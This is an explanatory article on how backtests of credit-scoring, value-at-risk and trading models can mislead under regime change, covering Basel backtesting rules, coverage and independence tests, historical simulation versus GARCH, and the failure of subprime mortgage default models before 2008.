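# How backtests of credit, risk and trading models misled in 2007–2009 and 2020

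## What a backtest shows and what a regime change is

A backtest is a test of a model's predictions or decisions against historical outcomes. Lenders, banks and trading firms run backtests before they use a model to make decisions, and most repeat them while the model is in use. The method assumes that the process that produced the past data will also produce the future data. A regime change is a change in that process that causes past relationships to break down. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic shock of 2020 both brought regime changes that disrupted models with good backtest results.

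### What each model automates, and what its backtest compares

Lenders use credit scores to automate decisions about whether to grant a loan and how to price it. They use scores to evaluate applications, find customers and manage existing accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). A scoring model takes in facts about a borrower and produces a score or a probability of default, often for the next twelve months. To backtest the model, the lender later compares the predicted probability with the share of borrowers who defaulted, usually grade by grade. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, made this comparison for 45 European banks. Lenders also track vintages, which are groups of loans made in the same period,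 so that analysts can compare one year's loans with the next year's at the same age.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as on 1% of days. A bank whose one-day VaR at that level is $50 million should lose more than $50 million on two or three trading days a year. Banks use VaR to set limits for their traders, and regulators have let them derive capital requirements from it. A VaR backtest compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed, and counts a day as an exception if the loss exceeded the VaR. Over 200 trading days, a sound 99% model should produce two exceptions on average, according to *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which set out the official test of the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors.

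The third family is trading strategies, which are rules for buying and selling without a human decision on each trade. A simple one might buy, every month, the shares that rose most over the past year. The backtest applies the rule to old prices and adds up the profit it would have made. Traders usually condense the result into a Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With an average return of 9%, a risk-free rate of 3% and a standard deviation of 12%, the ratio is 0.5. Nobody made these trades, so even the outcome is a reconstruction, and it normally assumes that the strategy's own orders would have barely moved prices.

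The families also differ in how soon their predictions can be checked. A VaR model's forecasts can be compared with outcomes about 250 times a year, while a one-year default prediction can't be checked until the year is over.

### Three ways to split the data

An in-sample test checks a model on the same data its developers fitted it to. Almost any flexible model looks more accurate in such a test than it really is, because the fitting procedure matches accidents of the sample as well as lasting patterns, a problem called overfitting.

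A random hold-out test deals with that problem. The developers set aside, say, 30% of the cases at random, fit the model to the rest and check it on the cases they set aside. In an out-of-time test, they check the model on data from a later period than the fitting data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, taught the difference before the crisis. Workshop slides from the OCC (2006) list the hold-out, or "in-time", sample and the out-of-time sample as separate items. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still names both kinds of testing.

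A random hold-out cannot reveal a change between years, because it spreads each year's loans evenly over the fitting data and the hold-out data. Suppose a lender made equal numbers of loans in three successive years, with default rates of 2%, 2% and 8%. After a random split, both parts show a default rate of 4%, so a model that predicts 4% passes. If the lender had instead fitted the model to the first two years and held out the third, the model would have predicted 2% and the outcome would have been 8%. If the change comes in year four, no way of dividing the first three years will show it. A hold-out estimates the model's error on the mix of years already in the sample, but the lender needs to know the error on the next year's loans.

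In Brazilian loan data, models fitted to individual banks lost most of their advantage over a system-wide model when tested on loans from a year later. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, used about 200,000 small-business loans a month from 425 institutions. For eight dates between 2014 and 2017, they fitted one model to the whole financial system and separate models to each of the five largest banks and to the remaining institutions as a group. They then compared how well the system-wide and separate models' predictions correlated with actual defaults at each bank or group. The separate model did better in 46 of 48 comparisons in-sample, in 42 on a hold-out sample from the same month, and in 26 on loans from twelve months later, close to the 24 expected by chance.

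The hold-out did reveal two badly overfitted models for one bank. Their correlation with defaults dropped by more than 40% outside the fitting data. But a lender who used the hold-out to choose between the two kinds of model would have picked the better one for the following year in only 30 of 48 cases.

Machine learning research has the same weakness on a larger scale. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to compare prediction methods for tabular data. In 53 of them the data may have shifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. The paper also tested methods on eight industrial datasets with dates, and splitting by time instead of at random changed which methods ranked highest.

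An out-of-time test detects only changes that occurred between the period used to fit the model and the period used to test it, so a model fitted to one calm year and tested on the next calm year will pass.

### Getting the order right and the level wrong

A model can sort borrowers correctly and still be badly wrong about how many will default. Rank ordering is the ability to place riskier cases above safer ones. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. Take a lender with three groups of 1,000 borrowers each:

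| Group | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 3% | 10 | 30 |
| Medium risk | 2% | 6% | 20 | 60 |
| High risk | 4% | 12% | 40 | 120 |

The order of the groups is perfect, and the level is wrong by a factor of three.

The usual measure of rank ordering is the Gini coefficient. It compares every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who did not, and equals the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the riskier score minus the share in which the defaulter had the safer one. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. If the predictions in the table had come true, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.29. With three times as many defaults it is 0.31, so an analyst who watched only this number would have seen a slight improvement.

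If the lender earns a margin of 3% on the money it lends and loses half of every loan that defaults, it would expect a profit of about 1.8% of the loan book based on the predictions. The actual defaults would produce a loss of 0.5% instead.

Specialists knew this before the crisis. In *Development and Validation of Credit-Scoring Models* (July 2007), Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues tested bankcard scores on both same-period and later data. They concluded that industry methods, carefully applied, could "robustly rank-order" applicants into the near future but were likely to fail at estimating future default rates. Workshop material from the OCC distinguished scores for granting loans, which generally identify relative risk, from models for pricing and allocating capital, which should measure absolute risk. This distinction is slightly too neat, because a lender also needs an estimate of absolute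 risk to set the cut-off for approval. VaR measures only absolute risk, while a trading rule that buys the top-ranked shares and sells the bottom-ranked ones depends mostly on the ranking.

### How the world can change under a model

The mix of cases can change while each kind of case carries the same risk as before. When a retirement home opens next to a clinic, the clinic sees more broken hips, although the risk at any given age is unchanged. In lending, this happens when a bank starts accepting a different kind of customer. Lenders watch for it with the population stability index, which compares the spread of scores among current borrowers with the spread in the development data. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 signals a possible change and one above 0.25 a significant one. The index needs no default data, so lenders can calculate it immediately, but as Yoshida and colleagues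 point out, it does not show whether a given score still carries the same risk. In their data, the index rose above 0.25 for three bank-specific models. Two were the overfitted ones, and the third still predicted better than the system-wide model.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can shift instead. For example, a borrower may have the same income, debts and credit score as last year's borrower but be twice as likely to default. The application doesn't show the higher risk, so the lender can detect it only as loans are repaid or default, which can take a year.

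Finally, people and other models can react to a model in ways that change the outcomes it predicts. For example, a navigation app that finds a quiet side street can congest it by sending thousands of drivers there. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions of this kind performative. A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. In the paper's lending example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that a model that predicts less risk and leads to cheaper loans may enable some borrowers who once looked risky to repay. In markets, price forecasts lead to trades, and trades move prices.

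Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The developer needs data from the distribution that the new model will produce, but a backtest uses data from the one that earlier models and habits produced.

A toy example from their paper, with numbers added here, shows the gap. Before anyone uses a model, an event happens to 70% of one type of case and 30% of another. A model fitted to these data predicts 70% and 30% and passes any historical test. Suppose that using the model then pushes each original rate further from 50%, by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The rates become 75% and 25%. Refitting to the new data moves them to 76.25% and 23.75%, and repeated refitting settles at about 76.7% and 23.3%. In the data, this reaction looks like a change in the mix of cases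 or in how their features relate to outcomes, but the model's use caused it. A longer history therefore does not help if nobody was using the model then.

### Many observations, one regime

A million loans from one housing boom contain a million observations but only one regime. The standard model of credit losses, which Casellina and colleagues build on, makes the reason precise. In it a borrower's creditworthiness has two parts, private luck and the state of the economy, and the borrower defaults when their weighted sum falls below a threshold. Private luck averages out over many borrowers. The economy does not, because all the borrowers share it. As the number of loans grows, the default rate therefore does not settle at the long-run probability of default, $PD$. In the version without carry-over from one year to the next, it settles at

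$$f(y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) - \sqrt{\rho}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy that year in standard deviations, $\rho$ is how strongly each borrower's outcome depends on the economy, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With a long-run default probability of 5% and a $\rho$ of 5%, the default rate settles at 2.8% in a year one standard deviation better than average and at 11% in a year two standard deviations worse. A lender with a million loans from the good year can measure the 2.8% with a standard error of less than two hundredths of a percentage point, but that measurement contains almost no information about the 11%. A model that predicts 3% would look slightly cautious in the good year's backtest, although it understates the long-run default probability by two fifths.

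Treating the loans as independent also distorts the test. With 200 borrowers and a default probability of 5%, the conventional threshold for rejecting a model is 15 defaults. The threshold rises to 20 with a $\rho$ of 5%, and to 27 if economic conditions also persist strongly from year to year. The conventional test is designed to reject a correct model 5% of the time. Casellina and colleagues ran simulations in which the same economy affected all borrowers and the default probability was 0.5%. The test rejected a correct model 10.3% of the time in the smallest portfolio, with 500 borrowers, and 27.5% of the time in the largest, with 10,000.

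VaR backtests have the same problem, although they count days instead of loans. The Basel Committee's test assumes that each day's result is independent of the others. The committee acknowledged in the same document that after a "major regime shift" a model could produce many exceptions in a short time, all with the same cause. Ten such exceptions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The committee regarded the underlying problem as "inherent in the reliance on past market behaviour". The larger samples used to test trading strategies don't help, because ten years of data on 3,000 shares contain about 7.5 million daily returns but may include only one crash or none.

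One partial remedy is to include loans from several regions or countries. This helps to the extent that their economies move separately, but not when a shock hits all of them at once. Another is to use a longer history, which adds regimes, but the further back it goes, the less its borrowers, products and laws resemble the present ones. Often that longer history does not exist. The 2026 staff paper uses European data covering more than eight million borrower-years, but describes them as too short for a formal assessment of how default rates carry over from one year to the next, because they span only eight calendar years.

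## Value-at-risk and its official backtest, 1995 to 2006

In April 1995 the Basel Committee proposed letting banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. Banks had asked for this after the committee proposed a standard formula in 1993. The final rules of January 1996 included an official backtest, because a bank that understates its VaR can hold less capital.

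### From market history to a daily VaR

Historical simulation became the most common method at large banks. To produce tonight's 1% VaR for tomorrow, a bank takes these steps:

1. It lists its current positions and the market factors that drive their value, such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices.
2. It looks up how each factor changed on each of the past 250 trading days.
3. It applies each day's changes to the current positions, which gives 250 hypothetical profits and losses.
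4. It sorts the results and reads off the third-worst, because 1% of 250 is 2.5. If the three worst results are losses of $80 million, $61 million and $50 million, the VaR is $50 million.

All 250 days carry equal weight, even if the market has since become much calmer or much wilder.

GARCH models, which the economist Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986, give recent days more influence. They rest on the observation that turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, a Federal Reserve paper that appeared in a journal in 2006, writes the simplest version, GARCH(1,1), as

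$$r_t = \sqrt{h_t}\,u_t, \qquad h_t = a_0 + a_1 r_{t-1}^2 + b_1 h_{t-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return on day $t$, $h_t$ is its variance, and $u_t$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The variance depends on a constant, the square of yesterday's return and yesterday's variance. The 1% VaR is $2.33\sqrt{h_t}$, because a normally distributed return has a 1% chance of falling more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean.

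Suppose $a_0$ is 0.02, $a_1$ is 0.10 and $b_1$ is 0.88, with returns in per cent. The long-run variance is $a_0/(1-a_1-b_1) = 1$, so on an ordinary day the VaR is 2.33% of the portfolio. After a loss of 5%, the variance rises to $0.02 + 0.10 \times 25 + 0.88 \times 1 = 3.40$ and the VaR rises to 4.30%. If the price doesn't change the next day, the VaR falls to 4.04%. A gain of 5% would have had the same effect as the loss, because the equation squares the return.

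Under historical simulation, by contrast, the same 5% loss becomes the worst of the 250 results, the old second-worst loss moves into third place, and the VaR rises only to the size of that loss. Pritsker calculated the effect for an investor holding the S&P 500 share index on October 19, 1987, the day of the largest crash in its history. The VaR for the next day would have been essentially unchanged, because the second- and third-worst returns of the preceding year were almost equal.

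### Testing the number of exceptions and their timing

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave analysts a test of coverage, which is the share of days with exceptions compared with the share the model promises. For $x$ exceptions in $T$ days and a promised rate $p$, the statistic is

$$LR_{uc} = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{x}}{(1-x/T)^{T-x}\,(x/T)^{x}}$$

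The numerator is the probability of the observed record if the promised rate is true, and the denominator is its probability at the rate that fits the record best. If the model is correct, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so analysts usually reject a model above that value. A 1% VaR passes with one to six exceptions in 250 days. It fails with seven or more, or with none, because the test also rejects models that are too cautious.

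Kupiec's statistic is the same whether the exceptions fall months apart or in a single week. The econometrician Peter Christoffersen addressed this in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998). If a VaR is right every day, an exception today should not change the probability of an exception tomorrow. The test therefore compares two rates, as Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, explain: $\pi_{01}$, the share of ordinary days that an exception follows, and $\pi_{11}$, the share of exceptions that another exception follows. With $T_{ij}$ for the number of times that state $j$ follows state $i$ (1 for an exception, 0 for an ordinary day) and $\pi$ for the overall rate, the statistic is

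$$LR_{ind} = -2\ln\frac{(1-\pi)^{T_{00}+T_{10}}\,\pi^{T_{01}+T_{11}}}{(1-\pi_{01})^{T_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{T_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{T_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{T_{11}}}$$

The threshold is again 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

A bank with four exceptions in 250 days has a Kupiec statistic of 0.8, a comfortable pass. Christoffersen's statistic is 23.5 if the four fall on successive days, so the model fails badly, and 0.1 if they fall months apart. But it is also 0.1 if they fall on every second day within a fortnight, because the test compares each day only with the next.

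### The Basel zones

The official backtest counts exceptions instead of using either statistic. Every quarter, a bank adds up its exceptions over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days), and the total determines the multiplier that its supervisor applies to its VaR.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
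| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The capital requirement used a ten-day VaR, which banks could calculate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. For example, a one-day VaR of $50 million gives a ten-day VaR of $158 million and a capital requirement of $474 million in the green zone or $632 million in the red zone.

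The Basel Committee chose the steps so that a higher multiplier would roughly make up for a VaR that was too low. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If results are normally distributed, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days. Multiplying the base multiplier of 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4.

In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, except that after a major regime shift a supervisor could instead require the bank to update its model as quickly as possible. The committee wanted supervisors to allow this exception "only under the most extraordinary circumstances".

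### How often a bad model stays green

If exceptions are independent and the true rate is $q$, the probability of a green result follows from the binomial distribution:

$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{250-k}$$

For a correct model, $q$ is 1%, the expected number of exceptions is 2.5 a year, and the probability of four or fewer is 89.2%. For a model with twice the promised rate of exceptions, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%.

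| True exception rate | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5.0 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10.0 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Kupiec's test is no better at this sample size, since a model with a true rate of 2% passes it about three times in four. The committee published the probabilities alongside its rules. It acknowledged that no single threshold would pass accurate models and reject inaccurate ones, but it preferred an imperfect test to "a purely judgmental standard".

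Missing a 2% model is a limited problem, because such a model's VaR is only about 12% too low if results are normally distributed. The scheme's more serious weakness is that it ignores whether exceptions cluster. Suppose a bank's VaR is correct, but then market volatility doubles for 20 trading days and the VaR does not change. During those 20 days the probability of an exception is 12% a day instead of 1%. The bank should expect 4.7 exceptions over the year, and it still has a 48% chance of finishing in the green zone, although its VaR was half what it should have been while volatility was high.

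### Too cautious, except in a crisis

Outside researchers had almost no data on how banks' own models performed before 2001. That year, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared daily VaRs with trading results at six large US banks. The data ran from January 1998 to March 2000, with a slightly earlier start for one bank. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2002.

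The banks' VaRs were mostly too high. At four of the six, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than three times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions in the 3,640 daily results, but the banks had only 16.

Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the US hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. In those three months the banks had more than three times as many exceptions as correct models would have produced. The losses could also be far larger than the VaR. At one bank, they exceeded it by an average of more than four standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

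One bank's good average was misleading. It had six exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly 1%, and its coverage statistic was close to zero, but five of the six came in the same three months. Christoffersen's test rejected this bank's model and one other. The test passed the model of a bank whose three exceptions all came during the crisis, presumably because they did not fall on successive days. Only the bank with six exceptions would have left Basel's green zone.

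Berkowitz and O'Brien also fitted a GARCH model to each bank's past trading results, without using any information about the bank's positions. The GARCH VaR was lower on average than the bank's own at five of the six banks, yet the largest losses beyond it were of similar size because of when it rose and fell. Between August and October 1998, the GARCH VaRs at four banks rose by 80% to 250% over their average for the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. GARCH produced 43 exceptions, close to the expected rate of 1%, but 20 of them came in the crisis months, and the independence test rejected it at two banks as well. The model's fitted parameters jumped when the crisis entered the data, which Berkowitz and O'Brien took as a sign of regime shifts that a standard GARCH model cannot represent.

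Berkowitz and O'Brien found several reasons for the banks' caution. Trading results included fees from customers, but VaR did not, so fees could offset a trading loss that would otherwise have counted as an exception. Some banks added up the VaRs of separate desks as if every desk would have its worst day at once. The backtest also penalized a bank only for having too many exceptions, which made a high VaR the safer choice for a bank that did not trust its model. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results as a rough correction for fees, the overall rate of exceptions rose to about 1%, but the exceptions became more clustered. The rules also contributed to the clustering by requiring VaR to reflect at least a year of market data, which prevented it from responding quickly to a change in volatility. Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank answered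 "very inaccurate!" to the question in the paper's title in his *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* at a conference in June 2001.

Later data showed the same caution, but included no comparable crisis to test it. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) also found that the VaRs of six large Canadian banks were too high from 1999 to 2005, according to *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014). *How historical simulation made me lazy* (Finger, 2006) noted that JP Morgan Chase reported three exceptions in four years and Société Générale none in three. Correct models would have produced about ten at JP Morgan Chase and seven or eight at Société Générale. The chance of a correct model going three years without an exception is about one in 1,900. Such records would have kept both banks in the green zone, but gave little indication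 of how fast their VaRs would rise if volatility rose. Exceptions at large US banks began to cluster after June 2007.

### Slow models and models that move markets

Pritsker explained why historical simulation is slow to reflect changes in risk. In a GARCH(1,1) market with variance at its long-run level, tomorrow's variance rises whenever today's return is more than one standard deviation from zero in either direction. That happens on about 32% of days. A 1% VaR from historical simulation can rise only after a loss larger than the VaR, which happens on 1% of days if the VaR is correct. It therefore misses an increase in risk on about 31% of days. Most of these increases are small, but they can accumulate. An investor who had bet against shares before the 1987 crash would have made a huge profit that day, and historical simulation would have shown no increase in risk.

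To measure the effect, Pritsker fitted GARCH models to several real exchange rates and used them to generate 200 years of artificial daily data for each, for which the true VaR is known exactly. Losses exceeded the estimated VaR on 1.5% of days, which looks acceptable. But in one two-year stretch for the British pound, the true VaR was 40% to 100% above the estimate for about ten weeks.

An ordinary backtest would have had difficulty detecting this. The errors in the VaR were highly persistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 from one day to the next and about 0.5 after 50 days. But the backtest records only whether each day had an exception, and the correlations between exceptions on nearby days were only 0.02 to 0.03. By Pritsker's method of calculation, a test based on the first six of these correlations would need roughly 9 to 21 years of daily data to detect a pattern that weak. Pritsker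 recommended testing VaR methods on data for which the true VaR is known, but the result then depends on the process that generates the data. Pritsker's artificial returns had normally distributed shocks. Real returns have more extreme values, so historical simulation often does better on real data than simple methods that assume normality.

Danielsson's *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000, journal version 2002) found serious faults in the faster methods as well. It compared four methods on daily prices from the 1990s for shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. A GARCH model with normal shocks produced between 0.37 and 2.18 times the expected number of exceptions, depending on the asset and the length of the data used to fit it. VaRs sometimes doubled overnight and then fell back. In late 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, the GARCH VaR for Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index reached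 19% and took more than a month to settle, mainly because of an 18% gain after the crash. A bank that used such a figure as a strict trading limit would have had to sell and rebuy positions constantly.

Danielsson's broader objection was that risk models help to create the risk they measure, because a VaR limit changes what traders do. When volatility rises, VaR rises, so banks breach their limits and sell, which pushes prices down further. Data from a calm period do not show this feedback, because few banks needed to sell at once. The economist Charles Goodhart had proposed in 1974 that any statistical relationship fails once policymakers rely on it. Danielsson added a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." The same kind of feedback was named "performative prediction" two decades later.

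Danielsson argued that VaR limits had worsened the 1998 crisis in this way. The data from the six US banks do not offer much support, because their VaRs changed little in those months and Berkowitz and O'Brien found no common movement among them. However, a bank's VaR can stay low because the bank has already sold, and the data do not cover hedge funds or foreign banks. Danielsson was more cautious about the 1996 rules, writing that it was "yet unknown" whether regulation made banks' behaviour uniform enough to escalate a crisis.

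Danielsson also objected that VaR doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. A VaR of $1 million is compatible with a worst loss of $1.1 million or of $100 million. A bank can even use options to lower its VaR while increasing its largest possible losses, by shifting losses beyond the 1% point that the regulator looks at. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a chosen percentile, would expose such a trade. And a loss that a bank expects to exceed two or three times a year has no obvious connection with the rare events that make banks fail.

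### Why banks preferred historical simulation

Banks had practical reasons for choosing historical simulation. O'Brien and Szerszen note that a large bank's trading results can depend on several thousand market factors. With 3,000 factors, a method that models their relationships explicitly has to estimate about 4.5 million correlations. Historical simulation doesn't have to estimate any, because it uses the changes in all the factors on each past day together. This also preserves the tendency of markets to fall together in a crash. Danielsson showed that models fitted to normal conditions underestimate this tendency. In Danielsson's comparison, historical simulation also gave steadier VaRs than GARCH, so traders' limits did not swing from day to day.

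A GARCH model of a bank's total trading results avoids having to model thousands of factors, but it cannot show which position to cut and does not account for traders doubling their bets. Its success in the study of the six US banks therefore supported using it as a check on the banks' models, and Berkowitz and O'Brien presented the two approaches as complementary.

Finger, who worked for the risk-model vendor RiskMetrics and so had an interest in the alternatives, listed the reasons risk managers usually gave for using historical simulation: it was easy to explain, conservative and free of assumptions, it captured extreme returns, and it gave insight into what could go wrong. Finger observed that no risk manager's list included good risk forecasts. Finger agreed that the method gave insight into what could go wrong, because a bank can ask how worried it should be about a repeat of a particular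 date. But the method does assume, among other things, that the past year is representative of tomorrow. Even if it is, 250 days is a small sample, and the true 1% VaR has only about an 80% chance of lying between the largest and the fifth-largest loss.

Filtered historical simulation, which Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper proposed in 1999, already offered a compromise. It divides each past return by the volatility that a GARCH model estimated for that day, then multiplies the result by today's estimate. A 2% loss from a calm month thus counts as a 4% loss if volatility has since doubled. Pritsker considered the method promising but warned that it needed a better treatment of changing correlations, and that two years of daily data might contain too few extreme days for an accurate ten-day VaR. None of the six banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied had systematically tried to model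 changes in volatility over time.

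## Mortgage default models and the end of the housing boom, 1997 to 2008

A mortgage default model predicts which borrowers will stop paying over the next few years. In the US housing boom, these models mattered most for subprime mortgages, which lenders made mainly to people with a record of missed payments. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so analysts had almost no data on it from before 1998, and house prices had risen in nearly every year since.

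### How a default model works and who used it

A basic model combines information about the borrower and the loan. The FICO score, developed by the company Fair Isaac, summarizes how a person has handled past debts. Most scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. The score doesn't include income or savings. The loan-to-value (LTV) ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so a loan of $180,000 on a $200,000 home has an LTV of 90%. The documentation level records whether the borrower proved their income and assets.

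House prices continue to affect the risk of default after the loan is made. Suppose the owner of that $200,000 home loses their job. If its price has risen by 15%, the owner can sell it for $230,000 and repay the lender. If the price has fallen by 15%, a sale brings in $170,000, less than the debt, and default becomes much more likely. Price changes therefore have little effect on defaults while owners have plenty of equity (the home's value minus the debt), but a large effect once the equity is nearly gone.

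Analysts often combine these inputs in a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{FICO} + \beta_2\,\text{LTV} + \dots$$

They estimate the coefficients $\beta$ from loans whose outcomes they already know, then apply them to new loans.

Lenders published daily "rate sheets" with an interest rate for each combination of risk characteristics, such as credit score and LTV (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*). They sold most of the loans for securitization, in which a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors claims on the payments, called tranches. The lowest tranche loses money first, and the AAA tranche at the top loses money only after losses have wiped out all the others. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) used default models to decide how much protection a tranche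 needed for each rating. Investors used similar models to price the securities, and the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used one in its stress test.

S&P's record in rating mortgage securities looked excellent. Of the 6,137 mortgage tranches it had rated AAA between 1978 and 2004, it had downgraded 0.5%, and 0.07% had defaulted. Of 4,826 tranches rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, it had upgraded 11.1% and downgraded 2.0%. However, the loan database behind S&P's model went back only to 1998.

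### A model that missed three quarters of the defaults

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argued that default models broke down because lenders changed how they chose borrowers. They studied securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009, working-paper version) fitted a logistic model of default within 24 months to 267,511 home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. The inputs were the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether it carried a penalty for early repayment, with separate coefficients for loans with full and low documentation. The paper then used the same coefficients to predict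 defaults for each later vintage.

| Vintage | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The last row probably understates the problem because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans had reached 24 months.

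An out-of-time test before the boom would have given little warning. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and tested it on loans from 1999, it underpredicted the 11.0% default rate by 0.9 percentage points. The same test on loans from 2000 gave an error of 1.0 percentage point on a default rate of 11.9%. Neither error differed significantly from zero.

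The predicted default rate fell after 2001 partly because borrowers looked safer, with the average FICO score rising from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004. The actual default rate also fell between the 2001 and 2003 vintages, so a lender who tracked only defaults would have seen an improvement while the model's predictions were getting worse.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high LTVs. In the 2006 vintage, underprediction was about 8 percentage points greater when the score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points greater when the LTV was 10 points higher. Refitting the model every year on all earlier vintages still left large errors. The average error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. With separate refitted models for each documentation level, the 2006 error was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points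 for the rest.

Even these refitted models used data that no lender had at the time. The model for 2006 loans used the 24-month outcomes of 2005 loans, some of which were not known until the end of 2007.

### Lenders stopped using what investors could not see

A loan officer can learn things about a borrower that never reach the investor's data file. The borrower's job may be insecure, for example, or the appraiser may have inflated the value of the home. The working paper calls this "soft" information, as opposed to "hard" information such as a credit score.

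A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect soft information, because it bears the losses. Selling the loans removes that reason, because investors pay the same price for any two loans with the same hard information. Checking the borrower costs money, and rejecting a weak borrower means giving up a profitable sale. In the working paper's theoretical model, lenders stop collecting soft information once the probability of selling a loan is high enough. Investors in the model understand this and pay less for the loans. A default model fitted to older loans is still wrong, because its inputs don't show that lenders have stopped collecting soft information.

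For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same score, LTV and documentation. Eighty have a 10% chance of default and twenty have a 50% chance, but only a careful loan officer can tell the two groups apart. If lenders reject the twenty, the default rate is 10%. If they stop checking and accept everybody, it is 18%, although every loan looks the same in the data.

Interest rates support this account. If lenders use soft information, borrowers with the same score and LTV should pay different rates. In 1997 the score and LTV explained only 3% of the variation in rates on new loans, but by 2006 they explained 50%. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, most at low scores. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, the spread should have widened. The published article also reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default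 as securitization increased.

One coefficient in the 1997–2000 model may show how past lending practice affects a default model. Among low-documentation loans, those with an LTV 10 points higher had about 5% lower odds of default, other things being equal. Borrowing more probably did not make these people safer. One explanation Rajan and colleagues offer is that lenders checked such borrowers especially carefully. Another is that the interest rate already captured some of the risk. If the first explanation is right, the coefficient reflected the lenders' checks as well as the borrowers' risk, and it became misleading when the checks stopped. Loans that combined high LTVs with incomplete documentation rose from almost none in 2001 to nearly 20% of new subprime loans at the end of 2006.

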